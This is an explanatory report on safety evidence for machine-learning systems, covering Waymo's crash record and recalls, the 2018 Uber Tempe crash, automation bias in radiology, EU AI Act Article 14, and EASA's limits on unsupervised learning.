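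Simulation results are part of the evidence in Waymo's safety case. The company says it tests each release candidate against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation. After release, it uses crash statistics to check whether the process worked.

### The crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

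| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts of about 3, 183 and 80 crashes, assuming that crashes occur independently and that the human rates are exact. The human rates are the less certain part. To estimate them, Waymo counts only passenger-vehicle crashes on surface streets and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where it drives most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent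 lower.

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers that covered 56.7 million miles. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes at intersections compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction in rear-end collisions was smaller, with 88 compared with 169 expected for human drivers, and these collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

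The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, did its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Because this judgement is subjective, at least two of them had to agree. Only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles and 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, and with only 64 crashes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 60 to 76 percent. The study is a preprint, and its data end in 2024.

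IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have about two crashes at their overall rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

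The difference between the two studies' results is harder to explain in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The studies count different crashes in different years and use different baselines. IIHS used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. If those districts are more dangerous, the IIHS comparison makes Waymo look less safe than it is, but the accuracy of Waymo's figure depends on weighting the districts correctly.

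Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless vehicles in reported crashes had no passengers. People were injured in 28 percent of driverless crashes, 44 percent of those with passengers in the driverless car, and 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 percent of the gap in injuries per crash. This can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82 percent, which compares rates per mile. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so Waymo's 82 percent reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty seats are not the main reason for its record.

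In a single-author preprint, Jang used a language model to classify the crashes. The model chose the right type in 74 percent of the cases he could check. One of his clearest results relies on structured federal data instead. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another driver hit them from behind. Human drivers hit the car in front as often as they were hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues likewise found that Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle in front was 91 percent lower than the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent lower.

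### Why the record can't settle the question of labels

All this is strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer crashes than human drivers on the city streets it covers, but it doesn't show that learning without labels made the service safe. The cars also have lidar, and their software follows speed limits and can't be impaired by alcohol. Other software can check some of its outputs because they are structured objects, and staff can help with unusual situations. Any of these could account for part of the reduction in crashes.

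To isolate the effect of training, a company would have to run two fleets that differed only in how their models learned. If one method led to 10 percent fewer injury crashes, the company would need to record about 1,400 injury crashes per fleet to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, that would take 2.1 billion miles per fleet, almost eight times what Waymo has driven in total. A simulator could run the comparison much faster, provided it accurately reproduced the situations the models handle badly.

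The totals also combine many software releases. A fault that lasted a few months has little effect on a record of 271 million miles, and a new release could be worse than earlier ones. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, but by the rule of three, this rules out only rates above 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22 there. Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison, and it leaves out freeways for a similar reason.

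### School buses, floods and closed freeways

In late 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Austin school district listed 19 cases, including one in which a student was reportedly still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The cars had usually slowed or stopped first, then set off again too early.

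According to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The software could therefore classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. The fault came from a conflict between two aims that people had chosen, not simply from a failure to detect the bus, so more labelled pictures of buses might not have prevented it.

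Waymo reported no collisions from these violations, so they would not have appeared in its crash statistics. The company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles by updating their software. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November 2025 had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

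Waymo issued two more recalls in the spring and early summer of 2026. It recalled 3,791 vehicles after an empty car slowed down for a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit but did not stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles after cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, and kept them off freeways while it worked on a fix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

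Waymo's cars were still having problems on freeways in November. California barred them from its freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls by the company. One concerned closed freeway lanes, with no reported collisions. The other came after a car followed a police officer's directions, had its view of the officer briefly blocked, and was then in a collision.

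These recalls show specific faults in places where the crash comparison has little or no data. They don't contradict the finding that Waymo has fewer crashes on city streets, and there is no equivalent list of faults for human drivers. Investigators are also examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

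NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's self-driving technology after 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Calculating an incident rate to compare with Waymo's would require knowing how many miles the Teslas had driven in comparable conditions.

### When the car asks for help

When a driverless Waymo car encounters a challenging or uncommon situation, its software can contact a human agent. The agent provides information to help the software interpret the scene, which is different from steering the car remotely. Waymo says this has been part of the design from the beginning, and that an outside audit found the programme consistent with industry best practice.

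Teoh and colleagues point out that federal crash data use one category for remote staff who operate a vehicle's controls and those who only advise it. Companies also fill in the form differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. The data therefore can't show which company's cars needed more help.

The more often cars ask for help, the more people a company needs to answer them. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, if each car asks once an hour and each answer takes two minutes, 100 agents will be busy on average. If the developers make the software more cautious and it asks five times as often, the company will need 500 agents, and more cars will have to wait in traffic for an answer.

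More caution helps only when the software's uncertainty rises with its risk of error. Suppose a lane is closed and the software requests help whenever its confidence in a decision is below 90 percent. It will request help if it is 60 percent confident that the lane is open, but drive on if it is 99 percent confident. According to the recall filing, the software in the school bus cases had concluded that it should proceed, so nothing obvious would have triggered a request for help. NHTSA began its first investigation of these cases after a news outlet reported on one of the cars, and the Austin school district then supplied its list of 19 violations.

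## Human monitors: the 2018 Tempe crash and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the school bus cases, people outside the company noticed a mistake that the software had not flagged. A common proposal for such errors is to have a person watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight for many high-risk systems. Uber was already relying on human oversight in 2018, when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

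### The argument for human oversight

For models trained without labels, the argument has four steps:

1. The training objective does not mention the hazard. Neither the photometric loss in depth estimation nor the entropy that Tent lowers has a term for a collision or a missed tumour.
2. Some dangerous errors therefore satisfy the objective. For example, placing a moving car at 200 metres instead of 20 can lower the photometric loss.
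3. Noticing such an error takes a judgement from outside the objective.
4. People can supply that judgement, so people should oversee the system.

The first two steps follow from how the losses are defined, and the experiments on X-rays, depth and adaptation support them. The third is hard to dispute, because a score that is the same for right and wrong answers can't distinguish them.

The fourth step is weaker, because outside judgement can come from sources other than people. Lidar measures the distance to a car without using the photometric loss. A labelled test set can show that a classifier reports every crossing as clear. Physical limits can also help. Guizilini and colleagues, for example, discarded training images in which the network had placed pixels below the road. None of these checks requires a person to watch the system while it runs.

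All of them still involve people, who must choose the sensor, label the test images and decide what counts as impossible. But they do this in advance, without time pressure, and colleagues can check their work. The argument therefore supports independent checking more directly than it supports constant watching.

A human monitor also needs information that does not depend on the model's output. A safety driver can look through the windscreen and see how near the car ahead is, but a control-room operator who sees only the model's map, with the car drawn at 200 metres, has no independent evidence that the map is wrong.

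People do have one advantage over sensors and rules, because nobody has to tell them beforehand what to look for. The National Academies committee expects systems on open roads to meet new objects and situations even within the conditions they were designed for. A driver who has never seen a plank sticking out sideways from a lorry will still keep away from it. Likewise, it took a person to recognise that the printed text on the COVID-19 scans was not a sign of disease. But a safety driver has a few seconds, whereas the researchers could take their time over those scans.

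How much a safety driver helps depends on how often the driver misses the software's errors. If the software mishandles p hazards per million miles and the driver misses a share m of them, p × m remain. A driver who misses one in three therefore cuts crashes to a third, and cutting them to a thousandth would require missing only one in a thousand.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. A safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving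 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The crash is evidence about human monitoring, not about unsupervised learning. The NTSB does not describe how Uber trained its perception software, but the software's named categories suggest that it learned at least partly from labelled examples. People also wrote the rules that delayed the braking.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car and operator |
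|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car is 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
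| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 1 | | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

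The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software mishandled the detections. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered them.

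Keeping her earlier positions would probably have been enough for the system to detect that she was crossing the road. The through lanes there are 4.1 metres wide, and a person walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses one in about three seconds, so two positions recorded a second apart would have shown her moving across the road instead of along it.

The changing labels were also a visible sign that the software was uncertain. The National Academies committee argues that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can. Uber's software kept the car at about 44 mph, apart from a slight slowdown for a planned right turn at the next junction.

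### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over during that time, but the software did not alert her when the second began. If it could still prevent the collision within those two limits after that second, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

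Uber told the NTSB it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The alarm rates in the water plant and the driving simulator suggest that this danger is real. But Uber's solution made the operator responsible for the emergencies that the software was least able to handle.

Even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Based on the logged speeds, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency. Full braking on that road, at 0.92 g, would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted at once, but under Uber's limits the deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Predicting her path earlier would have helped much more.

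The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system switched them off when it took control. According to Volvo and Uber, the two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its own system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

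Conventional automatic braking therefore offered a separate check that did not depend on the operator's attention. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between Uber's driving system and Volvo's automatic braking. Uber's test cars then drove with Volvo's braking switched on.

### The operator and the company

The operator had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and records show it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the console for almost 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road where it happened. At 45 mph, a car covers more than half a kilometre in that time. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the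 crash, but the tablet's records show no interaction.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The street lighting was good enough and nothing blocked the view. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, after the operator had looked up and too late for anyone to react.

Uber prohibited operators from using phones and had a camera pointed at them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings unless somebody reported a violation. In the year before the crash, Uber used such reviews to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

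Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. This removed a second person who could have noticed the pedestrian or seen the operator using a phone. The company also had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

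The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also lists Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car and a maximum speed of 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers spent at most four hours per shift behind the wheel. These changes addressed the causes the NTSB identified, but the agency said only that they began to solve the problem.

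### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

Psychologists had known for decades that people are poor at watching for rare events. In wartime experiments for the Royal Air Force, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Researchers call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement.

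The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes the problem worse. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they can't automate. The operator then has to supervise a machine that was supposed to do the job better than a person. When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over after months with little practice, and this takes more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

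Uber's arrangement fits this description. The software handled ordinary traffic, which a person could also have handled easily, and left emergencies to the operator, who had one second to act.

The operator had been looking down since the start of the trip, so Mackworth's half-hour decline does not explain the crash very well. The NTSB instead points to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. It cites research showing that people are less likely to detect a failure when failures are rarer. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Still, one driver's behaviour can't show that automation caused her distraction, since people also use their phones in ordinary cars.

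*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the more capable an AI system is, the harder it will be to supervise. Each remaining error is more likely to be missed, but the total risk can still fall. For example, if an improved system makes a tenth as many errors and its supervisor misses 60 percent of them instead of 20, the number of uncaught errors falls from 20 to 6 for every 100 errors the old system made. Developers who assume that the supervisor will still catch 80 percent would underestimate the remaining risk, because they would expect only 2 uncaught errors.

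### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had set the suggestions. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

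The results in the first two columns of figures come from *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The last column applies them to the 40 mammograms, 28 of which came with a correct suggestion.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
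| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70 percent of the time. The two less experienced groups of radiologists would have done better by accepting every suggestion, and the very experienced radiologists barely improved on that. As overseers, the radiologists missed most of the wrong suggestions and did not follow about one in five of the right ones.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. According to the review, the AI system was simulated. A 30 percent error rate is also high for a product a hospital would buy. Errors may be rarer in real products, but readers may then trust the system more and catch a smaller share of them. The figures also don't show how the same readers would have done without suggestions.

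A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings on their own, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to protect people better here than in the mammogram study, but the groups were small.

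AI can also draw readers' attention away from a disease that it misses. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they fixated on the cancers less often and for less time. The wrong advice apparently affected both where they looked and how they judged what they saw.

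Dratsch suggests several remedies in the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Software could show the probability of each output, hospitals could teach radiologists how the system produces its outputs, and radiologists could be made to feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities could make errors harder to catch if the model assigns high probabilities to wrong outputs, like a classifier that has collapsed under Tent, because radiologists would probably trust those outputs more.

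### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that the arrangements should be "appropriate and proportionate". The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, which a company guide, BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, summarises:

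- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Stop the system safely.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and can build in some oversight measures and specify others for the deployer to carry out. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. For an X-ray program, the manufacturer might supply a display that separates the image from the AI's rating, and the hospital would have to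 give its radiologists enough time to look at both.

Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, so the forum post's claim that it does not acknowledge the weaknesses of human supervision is unfair. The post's other criticism, that Article 14 does not seriously address those weaknesses, is stronger. The article requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and the experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough.

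The strictest rule in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes exceptions for some police, migration and asylum uses. The second person helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. If two people each missed 80 percent of wrong suggestions, as the inexperienced radiologists did, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss 64 percent of them. The share missed by both would probably be higher, since they would have seen the same suggestion.

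These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and in August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. In July 2026, the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by use, in Annex III | A safety component in a public water supply | 2 December 2027 |
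| Part of a regulated product, under Annex I | Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned, but until the new dates they can enforce only the parts that already apply.

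Article 14 will not apply directly to every system in these industries. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes factory robots, to a list of products that mainly follow their own sector's rules. The Commission must add the Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Cars and aircraft were already on that list, and European regulators have drafted their own levels of human authority for aircraft.

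### Green's objection and the conditions for effective oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, objects to rules that simply require a person to supervise an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Worse, the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human supervisor when critics question the algorithm. The supervisor may then take the blame for faults that the agency and the vendor should have fixed.

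Green studied government decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, but his objection fits the Tempe crash well. Article 14 did not exist in 2018 and would not have covered an American test car, but Uber could have claimed to meet much of its list. The operator had learned about the system's limitations, and she could take control at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. But Uber lacked evidence that an operator alone in the car would actually keep watching. The public and the company's managers could easily have taken her presence in the driver's seat for a safeguard.

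He proposes requiring an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all and to present evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out conditions that could help to assess such evidence. A person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has four things, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also discusses:

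- **Causal power:** the ability to influence the system and its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** knowledge of the relevant facts about the system and the situation.
- **Self-control:** the ability to act on one's own judgement and stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the aim of doing the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful than Green because they describe conditions under which oversight would work. But the four conditions are demanding, and all are necessary, so a stop button can't make up for missing information. If an organisation can't show that its overseers meet them, Green's objection applies, and a safety case should not count the overseers as protection. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that more meaningful and satisfying work could encourage good intentions, but also says that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting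 interests.

### When nothing looks wrong

A silent failure is a wrong output that raises no alarm and does not show in the system's own metrics. The factory detector that missed more defects after an image-processing update failed silently. The table applies the four conditions to a hypothetical inspector who oversees that detector and to the operator in Tempe.

| Condition | Operator in Tempe | Factory inspector |
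|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Could brake or steer at any time | Can stop the production line |
| Epistemic access | Had a clear view of the road, but no useful warning | Sees few alarms, as on any good day |
| Self-control | Looked down a third of the time | Stays attentive |
| Fitting intentions | Streamed a show against company rules | Wants to catch every defect |

The inspector lacks only epistemic access. Using a camera to check that the inspector is awake, or teaching the inspector about automation bias, would not help. Inspecting every product would reveal the problem, but it would also make the detector largely unnecessary.

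Products with known defects can give the inspector the missing information. Suppose the factory sends 20 of them through the detector each shift and investigates if the detector misses four or more. The factory would investigate in less than 1 percent of shifts at the simplest detector's miss rate before the update (4 percent), and in about 80 percent at its miss rate afterwards (26 percent). After the update, it would therefore have a 96 percent chance of finding the problem within two shifts. These figures assume that the detector's misses are independent and that the defects in the test products resemble those the factory really produces.

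Under Article 14, a provider could specify such a test as a measure for the deployer to carry out. The test would cost a factory very little, but a hospital would need scans with confirmed diagnoses from its current scanner, and a car company might have to stage the hazard on a track.

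## European aviation's limits on unsupervised learning

Aircraft makers will not apply Article 14 directly, because the EU leaves the details to its aviation regulator, EASA. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, describes the evidence EASA expects to ask for before it approves a machine-learning system. The paper isn't binding, but under it EASA would at first accept unsupervised learning only where a failure would have minor consequences. It would accept supervised learning where the consequences could be one level more severe.

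### Assurance levels and the harm behind them

Aviation engineers give each part of an aircraft an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause. The level determines how rigorous the evidence for that part must be. For a single item of software or hardware, it is called the item development assurance level (IDAL). The table combines the usual harm categories for large aeroplanes with EASA's initial limits.

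| IDAL | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | No | No |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | No | No |
| C | Much smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | No |
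| D | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | May be higher | Yes | Yes |

The assurance level depends on what an item does. Suppose a detector learns from unlabelled engine readings and warns the crew of unusual vibration. If the aircraft keeps its ordinary engine warnings, a failure of the detector might delay the crew only slightly, and level D would fit. If the manufacturer removed the ordinary warnings and relied on the detector, the same failure could leave the crew unaware of a failing engine. The detector would then need a higher level than EASA accepts for unsupervised learning.

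Air traffic management uses two other scales, SWAL 1 to 4 and AL 1 to 6, with level 1 the strictest on each. A software failure could contribute directly to a collision at the strict end, but would typically give controllers a little more work at SWAL 4 or AL 5. EASA bars supervised learning from SWAL 1 and 2 and from AL 1 to 3, and accepts unsupervised learning only at SWAL 4 or AL 5. On all three scales, the strictest level at which EASA accepts unsupervised learning is one step below the limit for supervised learning.

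EASA also restricts a common way of lowering a level. Engineers can often assign lower levels to two independent items that back each other up, because both would have to fail before anyone came to harm. EASA doesn't allow this for items inside an "AI/ML constituent", a package of one or more learned models and the conventional software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. A developer therefore can't put two networks in one package and certify each to a lower level. The wording is less clear on whether a conventional monitor outside the package could lower the package's level, as a designer using the Simplex pattern would hope.

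### What a generalisation bound promises

EASA says it set the lower ceiling because methods of showing compliance are less mature for unsupervised learning. It gives the example of Objective LM-04, which concerns generalisation bounds, or limits on how far a model's performance in operation can differ from its performance on the data used to assess it.

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives the simplest bound of this kind. Suppose a fixed model has an unknown error rate p, and testers measure an error rate p̂ on n independent labelled cases. Then

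P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To be 95 percent confident that the measured rate is within 1 percentage point of the true one, the testers set ε = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 cases. One person spending ten seconds on each case could check them all in about 51 hours.

The rule of three needs only 300 error-free cases to put an error rate below 1 percent. Hoeffding's inequality needs many more because it holds for every possible error rate, including 50 percent, where chance variation is largest. Its range is therefore much wider than necessary when errors are rare. If testers find 184 errors in 18,400 cases, the inequality places the true rate between 0 and 2 percent, while the usual statistical approximation gives 0.86 to 1.14 percent. The number of cases required grows with the inverse square of the margin, so narrowing the margin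 from 1 percentage point to 0.1 takes about 1.8 million cases.

The bound doesn't cover a model that updates itself after the test and may then collapse. It also weakens if developers use the test to choose a model. If they try 1,000 versions on the same test set and keep the best, any one of the 1,000 scores could be misleading by chance. To allow for this, they must multiply the right-hand side of the inequality by 1,000, which raises the number of test cases needed to about 53,000. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, warns that developers lose the guarantee unless they carefully control such comparisons.

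Developers would prefer a bound that works on their training data, because they have much more of it. But training picks one model from all the possible candidates, and a network with a million 32-bit parameters can take 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ forms. The same calculation then requires about 110 billion cases. Statisticians have sharper methods that avoid counting every possible network, but these rely on the assumptions that the National Academies committee found do not hold in practice.

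### The same bound without labels

Hoeffding's inequality also works without labels, because it applies to any score between 0 and 1. Suppose a self-supervised model learns from an aircraft's forward-camera video by minimizing the average error in the pixels it predicts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its average error on 18,400 independent unlabelled images is 0.020. With 95 percent confidence, its average error on similar images in operation will be between 0.010 and 0.030. This evidence takes little work to gather because nobody has to label the images.

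The bound limits the average error that the model is trained to minimize, but not the risk that it misses an aircraft. A distant aircraft, like the distant pedestrian in street video, barely affects that average. If the aircraft fills 20 by 10 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 frame, replacing it with sky in every frame would raise the average error by at most 0.0001, a hundredth of the margin in the bound. Reducing the margin to 0.0001 would take about 184 million images. Even then, testers would know the average error precisely but not whether missing aircraft contributed to it.

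To use the bound on average error to limit missed aircraft, an engineer would have to show that every missed aircraft raises the error for its frame by at least some amount c. The share of frames with a missed aircraft could then be no higher than the average error divided by c. In this example, c is at most 0.0001, so the limit is at least 0.020/0.0001 = 200, which is useless because no share can exceed 1. To limit misses to 1 frame in 1,000, the average error would have to be below one ten-millionth.

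A labelled test set avoids the problem because testers can count the missed aircraft, and the inequality then applies to the miss rate as it would for a supervised detector. For some unsupervised models, though, it is hard to say what the test set should contain. An airline can't, for example, collect a representative sample of engine faults that have never happened. In its short explanation, EASA doesn't distinguish between models that haven't been tested with labels and models that can't be, although only the second kind has to wait for better methods.

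### Learning assurance for an engine monitor

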